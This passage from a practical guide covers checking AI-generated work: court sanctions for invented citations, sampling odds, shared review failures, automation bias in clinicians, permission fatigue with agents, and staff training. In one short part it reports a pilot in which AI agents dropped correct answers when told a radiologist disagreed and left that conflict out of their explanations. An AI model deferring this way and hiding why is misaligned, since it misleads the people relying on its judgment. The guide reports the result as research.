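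An online search may not be an independent check either. A blog post, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), quotes a Guardian report about an English prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response generated during an internet search. A hurried reader can also misread results from a legal database. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how databases represent invented authorities that appear in real decisions. A search for a made-up case may therefore return a notice about it or a ruling that punishes someone for citing it, so the lawyer has to open the decision itself.

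AI reviews are still useful for finding things to check. If a model flags three doubtful citations and one turns out to be false, it has saved the lawyer time. If it flags none, the lawyer has learned little. Damien Charlotin, the French researcher who keeps the *AI Hallucination Cases* database, has built an AI-powered citation checker and told AFP he cannot guarantee it will make no mistakes.

### The usual error in each kind of output

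The five steps stay the same for every output, but the most likely error differs, and so does the check that finds it fastest.

| Output | Typical error | Quickest check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Cited legal or scholarly text | The source does not exist, or does not support the statement | Look up every citation, then read the cited passage |
| Summary of a file | An important event is missing | Search the file for key terms and compare the results with the summary |
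| Figures or a spreadsheet | A plausible total built on the wrong rows | Compare the row count and one total with the original records |
| Transcript or clinical note | A wrong drug or dose, a lost "not", or something nobody said | Read those items against the recording or prescription the same day |
| Translation | A changed number, a lost negative, or a wrong "he" or "she" | Match numbers and names, then ask a reader of both languages about the key sentences |

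Court records and working software support the checks for legal citations. The other checks are inferred from errors that AI tools are known to make, so an office should try them on a few outputs containing deliberate mistakes before relying on them.

### Cited text and the limits of sampling

A lawyer with 60 citations may be tempted to check only five. In *Flycatcher*, checking five at random would have had about a 75% chance of finding at least one of the 14 false cases. The chance of missing them all was 46/60 × 45/59 × 44/58 × 43/57 × 42/56, or about 25%. Someone who kept checking at random would, on average, have found the first false case on about the fourth check.

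The result is much worse when errors are rare.

| False cases among 60 | Chance that five random checks find one | Random checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 75% | 11 |
| 3 | 23% | 38 |
| 1 | 8% | 57 |

Looking up a few of a brief's cited cases at random is a sensible start, because one invented case is enough to send the whole brief back. But finding no false cases in five lookups proves very little, since that would happen about one time in 20 even if 26 of the 60 cases were false. A single false case can be enough for a sanction, and to be 95% sure of finding it, the lawyer would have to check nearly all 60 cases.

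Staff can check whether every cited case exists, rather than checking only a sample. CourtListener's free Citation Lookup takes one citation at a time. The Free Law Project also offers a version for developers, which checks all the citations in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million and flags those it cannot find. A flagged citation needs a closer look, since a real decision may be missing from the collection.

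A successful lookup shows only that the case exists. The lawyer still has to read it to see whether it supports the point, and use a citator, a service that tracks later rulings, to see whether another court has overturned it. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which observed in February 2026 that AI errors now often take the form of false quotations or statements of law. The lawyer can quickly check a quotation by searching the decision for a distinctive phrase from it. If the phrase isn't there, someone may have mistyped the quotation, or the tool may have invented it.

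Party names, quotations from legislation and attributed statements also need marking, along with case citations. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order that a federal court in Mississippi issued after a law clerk had used a generative AI tool. The order cited an appeal decision that does not exist, misidentified parties, contained invented extracts of legislation and attributed declarations to fictitious people. A citation lookup would have caught only the nonexistent decision, and finding the other errors required someone to open the statute and the case file.

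Scholarly references need the same two stages. First, the reader finds the article on the publisher's site or in a library catalogue and confirms that the title, authors and year belong together, because a tool can attach real authors to a paper they never wrote. Then the reader finds the number or claim in the article. The abstract is often not enough, since it may leave out an important qualification.

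Reading 60 cases takes far longer than looking them up, and can use up the time the tool saved. The judge in *Flycatcher* did not accept that as an excuse. She did not object to AI in legal research, but held that the lawyer would have broken the rules simply "by submitting cases without reading them", even if his explanation were true. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 towards the fees and costs of the attorney who had uncovered the false citations.

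### What the count of court cases cannot show

Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported that Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely attributes the fall to better models and tools. He also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

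He may be right, but the database can't show how often AI tools invent citations. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It omits fake cases that nobody noticed. It also omits filings in which a lawyer used AI and checked the result properly, so it lacks the total needed to calculate a rate. Its coverage also depends on referrals and on which courts publish their records, which is one reason the United States dominates it.

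The fall within 2026 is hard to interpret for the same reasons. Judges rule on filings made weeks or months earlier, and recent decisions may not be in the database yet. There were 117 cases in the first 54 days of the fourth quarter. At that pace the full quarter would have about 200, but later additions could raise the total. False quotations, which are harder for a court to notice, could also be increasing while invented cases decline.

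Other counts have similar limits. In Canada, Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 104 decisions about faulty use of AI in 2025 and 146 in the first nine months of 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 British entries, some only suspected or disputed. Lee classifies 64% as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms, but warns that this does not establish which group makes more errors.

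### Summaries, figures, notes and translations

The most useful check on a summary is to look for omissions. The next is to read the newest documents in the file, because a tool can present outdated information as current. For example, if the summary describes the father as living at home but last month's visit note records that he has moved out, a caseworker who reads the note can find the error in a couple of minutes.

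Figures are easy to accept because they look exact. For example, a tool might report total spending of £412,000 from a sheet with 5,000 payments, but skip 188 rows without warning because their dates were in a different format. The total would be plausible and the arithmetic correct. Comparing the number of rows used with the number in the sheet would reveal the gap, as would comparing the total with the ledger. Running the tool's formula again would repeat the mistake, so the recalculation should use a different method, such as filtering one month and adding it up separately.

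Inspecting data by eye has a mixed record. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study of 22 professional analysts who first asked what the tool had done and turned to the data when something seemed wrong. For them, inspecting the data could work as a check. Another study found that the same habit made people overconfident in wrong results. Where nobody knows what the right answer should look like, staff can make a table of five or six rows, work out the answer by hand and see whether the tool's method reproduces it. The table should include an awkward case, such as a refund or a blank cell.

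An accountant who receives a tax calculation from an AI tool has to check the rate and the threshold as well as the arithmetic, because the arithmetic can be correct even when the rule applied is wrong. In *Using AI with confidence*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, Hearn (2026) advises accountants to check every technical claim against a trusted source and to treat the AI's answer only as a starting point.

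The best person to check a transcript or clinical note is someone who was in the room, ideally on the same day. Before opening the note, a nurse can write down the three or four things that mattered in the conversation. The nurse then checks drugs, doses, left and right, and every negative, since losing the "no" from "no chest pain" reverses the meaning. Wrong drug names were a common error in the Ontario test, so the nurse should compare each one with the prescription rather than rely on memory, because a tired person may also confuse names that sound alike.

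If a note includes a statement that nobody made, it is harder to find the error by playing parts of the recording, because no part corresponds to the statement. Someone who took part in the conversation can catch the error from memory, as did the social worker whose client had never mentioned suicide. A colleague who inherits the note has to play the whole recording or ask someone who was there. If the service deletes its recordings after a few days, checking later may be impossible, so staff should record in the note whether anyone checked it in time.

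Translations are especially hard to check because staff often can't read one of the languages. They can still compare the numbers, dates, names and number of paragraphs with the original. This takes a minute or two and catches errors such as a deadline changed from 14 days to 40 or a missing paragraph, but it can't show whether the meaning of a sentence has changed.

Some changes in meaning come from differences between the languages. Turkish uses the same pronoun, *o*, for "he" and "she". If a mother's statement in Turkish describes who hit the child, the tool may have to choose between "he" and "she", and an English reader won't see that it chose. Translating the text back into Turkish would restore the *o* and appear to confirm the translation. Someone who reads both languages has to check the decisive sentences against the original. If nobody in the office can, the office needs a qualified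 translator for those sentences, even if the tool translates the rest.

### Checking a spreadsheet without seeing it

Many of these checks assume that staff can quickly glance at an output. Blind staff usually work with a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud or sends it to a braille display. They can't glance down a column to see whether one number is ten times longer than the rest. Kelley and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Perera and colleagues, which looked at blind people using generative AI in spreadsheets. The participants cross-checked results and consulted search engines, as sighted people do, but their checking was more complex and different in kind.

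*Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) examined how blind users check AI instructions for technical support. They carried out each step, listened to the screen reader and often went back to make sure that nothing else had changed. Tasks that take a sighted person seconds could take them minutes. One participant repeated the suggested steps two or three times, wondering what they had missed, before concluding that the instructions were wrong.

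The effort of checking influences what people check. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) cites earlier work in which blind and low-vision people decided whether to verify an answer according to the stakes, whether they could verify it at all and how believable it seemed. Judging believability, like becoming suspicious, depends on knowing the subject. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), one participant caught an error in a measurement task because they knew the subject. The system gave no warning, so someone new to the subject would have had no help in spotting the error.

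An institution can make a spreadsheet easier to check with a screen reader by putting the checks into cells. A formula can compare the sheet's total with the ledger and return "match" or "differs by £3,200". Another can count the rows the tool used and the rows it skipped. A third can list the addresses of cells whose formula differs from the one above. A screen reader can read these results directly, whereas its user won't know that a cell is red unless the program also describes the colour in words. The formulas should come from a colleague or a tested template, because a check the tool wrote may contain the same mistake as the sheet. Before adopting the formulas, the institution should ask blind staff to try them on a sheet with known errors. It should also include the extra checking time in any estimate of what the tool saves.

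## Sharing the checking among colleagues

In December 2025 an Illinois judge ordered the law firm Goldberg Segalla to pay $49,500, and its lead trial lawyer another $10,000, over a motion that cited *Mack v. Anderson*, a decision ChatGPT had invented. The firm was defending the Chicago Housing Authority and had filed the motion to challenge a $24 million verdict over two children harmed by lead paint. Four of the firm's partners had worked on the motion, but nobody at the firm questioned the case until the other side reported that it did not exist.

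### What each reviewer left to the others

According to the Circuit Court of Cook County's order in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025), a law firm partner who drafted part of a motion had not read the cases ChatGPT gave her. She expected several layers of review to follow. The lead lawyer, who signed the motion, checked it for typing errors and mistakes about the trial. He told the judge that nobody expected him to "cite check over 58 cases", and that he had relied on the partner who co-led the firm's appeals group.

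Several people reviewed the motion, but apparently none of them had the job of reading the cases, so a fifth reviewer who understood the task the same way would have made no difference.

The firm's rules didn't help either. Until five days before the filing, the firm banned AI unless it had approved the use. The new policy let lawyers use AI but required them to review its output "meticulously". That made the drafter solely responsible for checking, and she neither checked the output nor told her colleagues she had used ChatGPT. The lead lawyer said he had no reason to suspect an invented case because the firm prohibited AI. A ban can weaken review because reviewers stop looking for mistakes they believe can't happen, and staff who break the ban have a reason to keep quiet.

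AI may not have caused all the errors. The opposing lawyer listed 14 places where the motion cited cases for points they did not establish. The firm attributed only two false citations, across three filings, to AI. Reading the cases would have exposed the errors, whether AI or a person had made them. The opposing lawyer spent 59.5 hours on this work, which the two payments cover at $1,000 an hour.

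The judge considered the argument that a lead lawyer can't read every case his partners cite, but held that a reasonable check had to include at least *Mack*, a newly discovered, favourable decision on the trial's central dispute. Managers in other fields could adopt the same minimum. Someone who signs a long document should personally check the statements that would change the decision, especially a convenient one that nobody had found before.

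Two reviewers can catch fewer errors than one, even when both look for the same errors. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80% of errors. If two reviewers each relax because the other is there, and each independently catches 50%, together they catch 75% and take up to twice as long. An institution avoids this by giving each person a separate task, such as looking up every reference or searching the file for omissions, and telling them that nobody else will do it.

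### What people who sign are answerable for

In February 2026 a federal judge in Kansas ruled on five lawyers who had signed two filings with false citations. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 2026), she held that each signature certified a reasonable inquiry into the law, a duty no signer could delegate. She found that all five had broken this rule but gave them different penalties. The National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations* reports fines totaling $12,000, which puts the local lawyer's share at $1,000.

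| Signer | What he did before the filing | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Outside lawyer who drafted the text | Used ChatGPT and checked none of its citations | $5,000 |
| Lead lawyer | Did not read the filings | $3,000 |
| Senior colleague | Did not read the filings | $3,000 |
| Local lawyer | Read them but checked no citations | $1,000 |
| Junior lawyer | Added exhibit numbers and small corrections | None |

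The local lawyer's account is the most useful for anyone designing a review. He had once corrected a citation in an earlier draft because it looked incomplete. This time he read both documents in full, but he was in effect checking only what looked odd, and nothing did.

The judge thought the junior lawyer's superiors had put him in an "untenable position". Nobody had asked him to question the work of a colleague with 30 years' experience. An office shouldn't count a junior's read-through as a review unless the junior has the time to check and the authority to object.

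Two Delaware rulings from November 2026 were more lenient towards people further from the drafting. *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (Krebs, 2026) reports that a partner in *Leiske v. Kidd* had to pay $2,500 for a brief with AI errors. The partner had attributed the failure to an oversight in a paralegal's citation check. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) says the firm avoided sanctions because of its policy. But the policy protected only the firm, since the false citations still reached the court. In the corrected brief, the partner removed the quotation marks from invented quotations and kept the wrong descriptions of the cases.

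In the other Delaware case, a federal judge found three lawyers in breach but penalised only two, with $3,000 sanctions. Keckley (2026) reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* that the third, the local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. The Kansas local lawyer, who received his drafts on the day they were due, was fined. Late delivery may therefore not excuse a lawyer who signs, so it is a good reason to refuse to sign or to ask for more time.

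Discussing a draft does not replace checking it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides + "Rubberstamp[ing]" by "Local Counsel"* (2026) describes a dispute in which a Mississippi judge found nonexistent cases in both sides' briefs in June 2026. One of the local lawyers had discussed the substance of the drafts with their author but had not looked up the citations.

These rulings apply American court rules, and other professions have their own. They also don't show how often colleagues catch errors, because a brief that a colleague corrects in time never leads to a sanction. They do show that a list of signatures is poor evidence that the work was checked. The Kansas judge pointed out that the lawyers who hadn't read the filings could have left their names off.

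Punishing the drafter doesn't fix the review process. Goldberg Segalla fired its drafter. In another case, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania remarked that a senior lawyer had fired a new colleague over false citations without explaining her own failure to read the cases. Staff who expect to be fired are less likely to tell reviewers which parts came from an AI tool.

### A consultancy's invented references

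There is usually no opponent paid to find mistakes in a consultant's report. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte Australia would refund part of the A$440,000 it had received for a government report on welfare compliance. The 237-page report cited academic works that do not exist and included a made-up quotation attributed to a federal court judgment. A revised version disclosed the use of a generative AI system.

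Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, found the errors after the government had published the report. He became suspicious when he saw a book attributed to a law professor whose work he knew, on a subject outside her field. Few reviewers would have spotted that mistake, but any of them could have found it by looking up the book. An office should therefore assign somebody to look up every reference rather than rely on a reviewer who happens to know the author's work.

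Hom (2026), in *AI Output*, a blog post for internal auditors, mentions headlines about a few well-known accounting firms that had published material invented by AI, in some cases after human reviewers had missed nonexistent sources.

### Seeing the tool's answer first

A reviewer with a clear task may still be unable to judge independently after seeing the tool's answer. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases, according to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026).

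Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

The fall in accuracy overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because it compares them with right suggestions rather than with unaided work. Right suggestions probably helped the radiologists, and some of the mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway. The tool's 30% error rate is also far above what a hospital would accept. Still, a second reader who has seen the same wrong suggestion is a weak safeguard. If two very experienced readers each had a 54.5% chance of being wrong after seeing it, both would be wrong about 30% of the time, even if their errors were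 otherwise unrelated.

Wrong advice from a colleague can also mislead staff. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians did worse when given wrong advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. The second reader should therefore give their own answer before seeing the tool's or the first reader's.

The precaution also applies when the second reader is an AI system. Roy and colleagues had AI agents answer questions about medical images, then gave them a false finding. The strongest model abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding appeared as a radiologist's statement, but in only 1 of 13 when it came from a software tool. The agents' explanations almost never mentioned the conflict with the finding. This was a small pilot, and the format of the message changed along with its supposed source, so the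 result doesn't prove that the radiologist's authority caused the difference. But asking a chatbot "My colleague says this is correct, do you agree?" may make it more likely to agree.

### Judging first and reading twice

One remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs with 199 participants, who had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so the colleagues who most need this remedy may benefit least from it.

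Deciding before seeing the AI's opinion doesn't always produce better results. Everett and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which clinicians received an AI system's opinion either before or after forming their own. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, note that both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but did not clearly beat the AI alone. In a preprint of the trial, which involved 70 clinicians, average scores were 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second and 75% with conventional resources. The difference between AI first and AI second was not statistically significant.

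The findings of the mammography experiment and this trial are compatible. The AI in Everett's trial was usually right, so seeing its opinion early usually helped, and an average score can hide the harm in the few cases where it was wrong. Whether reviewers judge a case before or after seeing the AI's opinion matters most when a wrong answer would do serious damage and they could have reached the right one on their own.

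Another remedy is an independent second reader, which many European breast-screening programmes use. If each reader catches 60% of errors, and what one misses is unrelated to what the other misses, together they catch 84%. The office has to pay for the second reading and for settling disagreements.

It may be best for the strongest reader to do the unaided reading. Roy and colleagues cite Povyakalo and colleagues' study of older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the least discerning readers but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discerning.

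In an invented example, a team has 40 files a month, with three important questions about each. Answering the questions from the notes takes 15 minutes per file. Checking the tool's answers against their sources takes 5 minutes, and comparing two sets of answers takes 2 minutes.

| Arrangement | Time per month | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| One person checks the tool's answers | 3 hours 20 minutes | Unsupported statements |
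| One person answers first, then compares | 11 hours 20 minutes | Being led by the tool |
| One checks, and a colleague answers all files independently | 14 hours 40 minutes | Being led by the tool, and one person's blind spots |
| One checks, and a colleague answers 10 high-risk files independently | 6 hours 10 minutes | The same, for those 10 files |

Without the tool, the team would need 10 hours. Answering first on every file therefore takes longer than not using the tool, and makes sense only if the comparison catches enough human mistakes. With a second reader for the 10 high-risk files, the team still saves nearly four hours. The team should choose those files by how much harm a mistake would do, because the tool's confidence may be unreliable.

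### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After many images without a tool, people stop searching sooner because "nothing there" is nearly always right.

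Checking text is a different task, but experience with other automated aids suggests the same conclusion. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey on how people become more complacent as an aid appears more reliable.

A better tool can still leave fewer errors in the finished work. With the miss rates from the image experiment, a tool that makes 100 errors in 1,000 items would leave 16 undetected, and one that makes 10 would leave 3. But reviewers who caught 84% of errors before an upgrade might catch only 70% after it, so it is a mistake to assume the rate will hold. An office can counter this drop with short review sessions and seeded errors. It can also ask reviewers to record something they can find only in the source, such as the date of the case note behind each important statement, because they could tick a box marked "checked" without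 opening the source.

Agents that ask for permission create the same difficulty many times a day. A caseworker who has approved 100 harmless requests to open files may well approve the 101st without reading it, even if it would send a file to the wrong address. Hospitals have long had this problem with prescribing software. Van der Sijs and colleagues reported in a 2006 review that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so clinicians were often right to override them and got into the habit of doing so.

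The solution is for the agent to ask for approval less often. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that confining its coding agent to one area of the computer had cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. A council could let an agent read one case folder freely and require approval only before it deletes something, changes an official record or sends information outside the council. The request should state the exact action, such as "Send the injury summary to this address", so that the caseworker can judge it without retracing the previous hour's work.

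### A note that travels with the work

Reviewers can't divide the checking sensibly unless they know what has already happened to a document. The drafter in the Kansas case could not say why he had never checked his citations, but suggested he might have believed he already had. A written note would have shown him and the four people who signed after him whether the citations had been checked.

Some courts already require a version of this. A list kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray includes a Delaware order from August 2025 that applies to any further use of generative AI in the case. The parties must name the tool, identify the passages it helped to draft and swear that all the AI-generated material is accurate. Colleagues need the individual checks instead, so the caseworker could expand the two-line note on the family's summary like this:

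| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | Summary for the review meeting, version 2, 6 November |
| Written by the tool | History, injuries and household. I wrote "Current concerns" |
| Checked | All three injuries and their dates, both court orders, who lives in the home |
| Against what | Original case notes and signed orders, opened in the records system |
| By whom | R. Ahmed, social worker, 35 minutes |
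| Corrected | "All before the age of four" was wrong. She was four at the third injury |
| Not checked | School letters, 18 unreadable scans, hospital visits before 2018 |

"By whom" names the person who opened the notes, even if a manager signs the summary. The version number matters because a later edit by a colleague or the tool can introduce an error that R. Ahmed never saw. The correction is a warning to the next reader that the tool has already got an age wrong.

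A reviewer with limited time will find the last row most useful. A manager with 20 minutes should spend them on the scans, or on searching the older notes for hospital visits, not on confirming the three injuries again. If the remaining gap could change the decision, the meeting should wait until somebody has filled it.

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a note with the entry "quotations corrected, descriptions of the cases not checked" would have shown colleagues what was still wrong with the second brief. But a note helps only if staff fill it in honestly. They will leave "Not checked" blank if managers treat every entry there as a failure, so managers have to accept incomplete checks and decide who will finish them.

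### What a verifier's name adds

When one named person checks AI-generated material, it can spare many others from repeating the work. Dang and Nguyen studied a first-year economics course at a British university, where a teaching assistant checked AI-generated podcasts, question sheets and study guides against the course documents before students received them. The materials carried the label "AI-generated and academically verified" and the assistant's name. The assistant estimated that producing and checking each weekly set took about 30 minutes, or 2.5 hours over five weeks for 85 students.

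Only the second half of the course received the materials. Access was associated with a gain of 2.34 marks out of 50, compared with the first half and with the previous year's students. Most of this gain came from a fall of 1.61 marks in the half without the materials, since marks in the half with them rose by only 0.73. The share of marks below 60% was 24.7 percentage points lower than the comparison predicted. This result held when the lowest-scoring students from the previous year were excluded, but the average gain did not reliably hold.

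None of this shows how much the checking helped, because no group received the same materials unchecked. Extra study guides might have helped just as much without anyone's name on them. The evidence on the effect of the name comes from notes of informal conversations with 36 students, one of whom said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA", meaning the teaching assistant. Students knew her from tutorials, so they might trust an unfamiliar name or a department's stamp less.

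One objection is that such a label makes the next reader stop checking. Dang and Nguyen conclude that it did not end students' scrutiny, and one student said that verification made him more critical. But another said she had been listening for mistakes until she learned of the check, and then relaxed. A third was glad to concentrate on understanding instead of fact-checking. These accounts suggest that at least some students checked less, which was partly the purpose of the label.

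Whether that is harmful depends on how good the first check was. Suppose readers catch 40% of errors without a label and 10% with one. If the verifier catches 80% of errors first, verifier and readers together catch 82%, about twice as many as readers alone. If the verifier hurries and catches only 20%, the total falls to 28%, below the 40% that readers catch with no verifier or label. With these figures, the label does harm if the verifier catches less than a third of the errors.

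Dang and Nguyen recognise that a label can stay in use after the checking behind it has become less careful, particularly when the volume of AI material grows faster than the time available to verify it. They recommend logging the time spent checking each item and the changes made. If a verifier who used to spend 30 minutes on a set and correct four errors now spends five minutes and corrects none, the tool may have improved or the checking may have lapsed. The office should have someone else check a few of those sets from scratch before it keeps using the label.

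## Training staff and keeping their skills

Assigning someone to check an AI tool's output helps little if that person can't find the errors, so institutions that adopt a tool usually train their staff. Much of this training explains how language models work or teaches people to write better requests. The few experiments that counted errors give little reason to think either kind of training helps staff catch wrong answers. Practice on real mistakes looks more promising, though the evidence for it is thin.

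### Five skills a manager can observe

To find out whether a caseworker can use a summarising tool safely, a manager has to watch them use it on a file the manager already knows, because a training certificate shows only that someone attended.

| Skill | What the manager would see |
|---|---|
| Tell which tasks the tool does badly | Picks out, from ten requests, the ones this tool often gets wrong, before seeing any output |
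| Trace a statement to its source | Finds the note behind "the mother has stopped drinking", with its author and date, or reports that there is none |
| Spot an omission | Finds the hospital visit that the summary leaves out |
| Stop and escalate | Puts the summary aside because 18 letters were unreadable, and contacts someone who can get them read |
| Explain the check | Tells a colleague or the family what they compared with what, and what they did not check |

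The last skill is explaining and defending the work, which is easy to neglect because it comes after the work is done. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) requires students at Lehigh University to be able to explain and defend every claim they submit, whatever part AI played in producing it. A caseworker who can defend a claim only by saying that the tool is usually reliable hasn't checked that claim.

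Knowing how a model works doesn't teach staff to check its output. Someone who can explain next-word prediction well may still not think to check a draft by searching the file for "fracture". The explanation is worth ten minutes of training because it tells staff why false sentences read as well as true ones. Training in prompt writing is also useful, since a clearer request often produces a better draft, but it doesn't help staff find errors in the draft.

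### The trial with 44 trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. Half had access to the original recommendations, while the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

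Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They scored the diagnoses each participant considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score, mean (standard deviation) | 84.9% (19.7) | 73.3% (30.5) | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
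| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the 14-point overall gap means scores were about 28 points lower where the advice was wrong. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. A physician who never looked at the advice couldn't be misled by it, so the harm to those who did look was probably greater.

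The trial shows that trained physicians can still be badly misled by advice they are free to ignore. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because it had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have lost more than 14 points. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with the flawed recommendations than they would have with none.

Two related trials don't fill the gap because all their participants had AI training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes one, with 60 participants. The other is the traffic-light trial, with 72 physicians.

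### Comparing trained people with untrained people

Puppart and Aru compared high-school students with and without training in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025). One group read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the students then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong, and they adopted about 52% of the wrong ones. OwnYourAI, a vendor, notes in a summary for businesses that the trained students were no better at rejecting wrong suggestions and were more likely to ignore right ones.

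Training in prompting may have made consultants less accurate in the experiment whose break-even figures appeared earlier. Researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to three conditions (Harvard's D^3 Institute, 2026). On the problem that GPT-4 handled badly, about 70% of those who had only the model were right, compared with 60% of those who also received an overview of how to prompt it. With roughly 125 people in each group, a ten-point gap would arise by chance about one time in ten. Even so, these figures offer little support for prompt training as a safeguard.

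Warning people that an AI system makes errors can help them reject its wrong advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people judged whether invented tissue samples had more dark or light cells, with advice from a simulated AI system that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group was told that the system was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements mean the same, but students who were told about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also helped.

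The third experiment added a group who worked without the AI. Participants who had the AI and the warning made fewer errors than those who had the AI alone, but more than those who had no AI. The task was easy enough that most people could have done it well unaided.

Letting people see a tool fail during training may work better than telling them that it can. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid fail, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen it fail later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, though still not all of it. The experiment was too small to establish whether they also followed fewer wrong diagnoses.

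Evidence from schools is also somewhat encouraging. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. But regulating one's use of a tool is a different skill from catching its errors, and none of these comparisons involved caseworkers, nurses or lawyers checking the kind of documents they sign. An institution will therefore have to measure the effects of its own training to know whether it works.

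### Teaching staff where a tool fails

One kind of training gives staff a short list of the tasks a particular tool gets wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked why an earlier attempt at this, by Mozannar and colleagues, had improved people's accuracy in classifying images with an AI model but not in answering exam questions with a language model. They use two measures to decide whether a failure pattern is worth teaching:

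- **Coverage** is the share of all the tool's errors that fall within the pattern.
- **Error ratio** is the number of wrong outputs within the pattern divided by the number of right ones.

Suppose an office audits 400 statements from its summarising tool and finds 40 errors. Thirty of the statements convert expressions such as "three weeks later" into dates, and 12 of those are wrong. This pattern covers 12 of the 40 errors, a coverage of 30%, and its error ratio is 12 wrong statements to 18 correct ones, or 0.67. It is worth teaching because staff can easily recognise such statements and two in five are wrong. A pattern such as "the tool struggles with complicated families" might cover more errors, but it would also cover so many correct statements that staff would soon disregard it.

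Stringham and colleagues searched a set of school mathematics problems for types that a model got wrong at least one time in three (an error ratio of at least 0.5). GPT-3.5-turbo had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. Staff who learned to recognize that type would have no special warning of the other 88.8% of errors. The true shares may be higher because the analysis left out one type of problem with 0% accuracy. These models are all old, but if errors also become more scattered as current tools improve, a list of weak spots will protect staff less with each upgrade. The office would also have to redo the list each time.

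In one user study, teaching people the patterns in a model's errors helped them anticipate when it would be wrong, but did not improve the combined accuracy of person and model. A person may recognise that the tool is likely to fail and still be unable to solve the problem. Recognising a likely failure is useful in an office only if staff know whom to ask and have permission to delay the work, so training on the tool's weak spots also has to cover how to escalate problems.

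### Literacy scores

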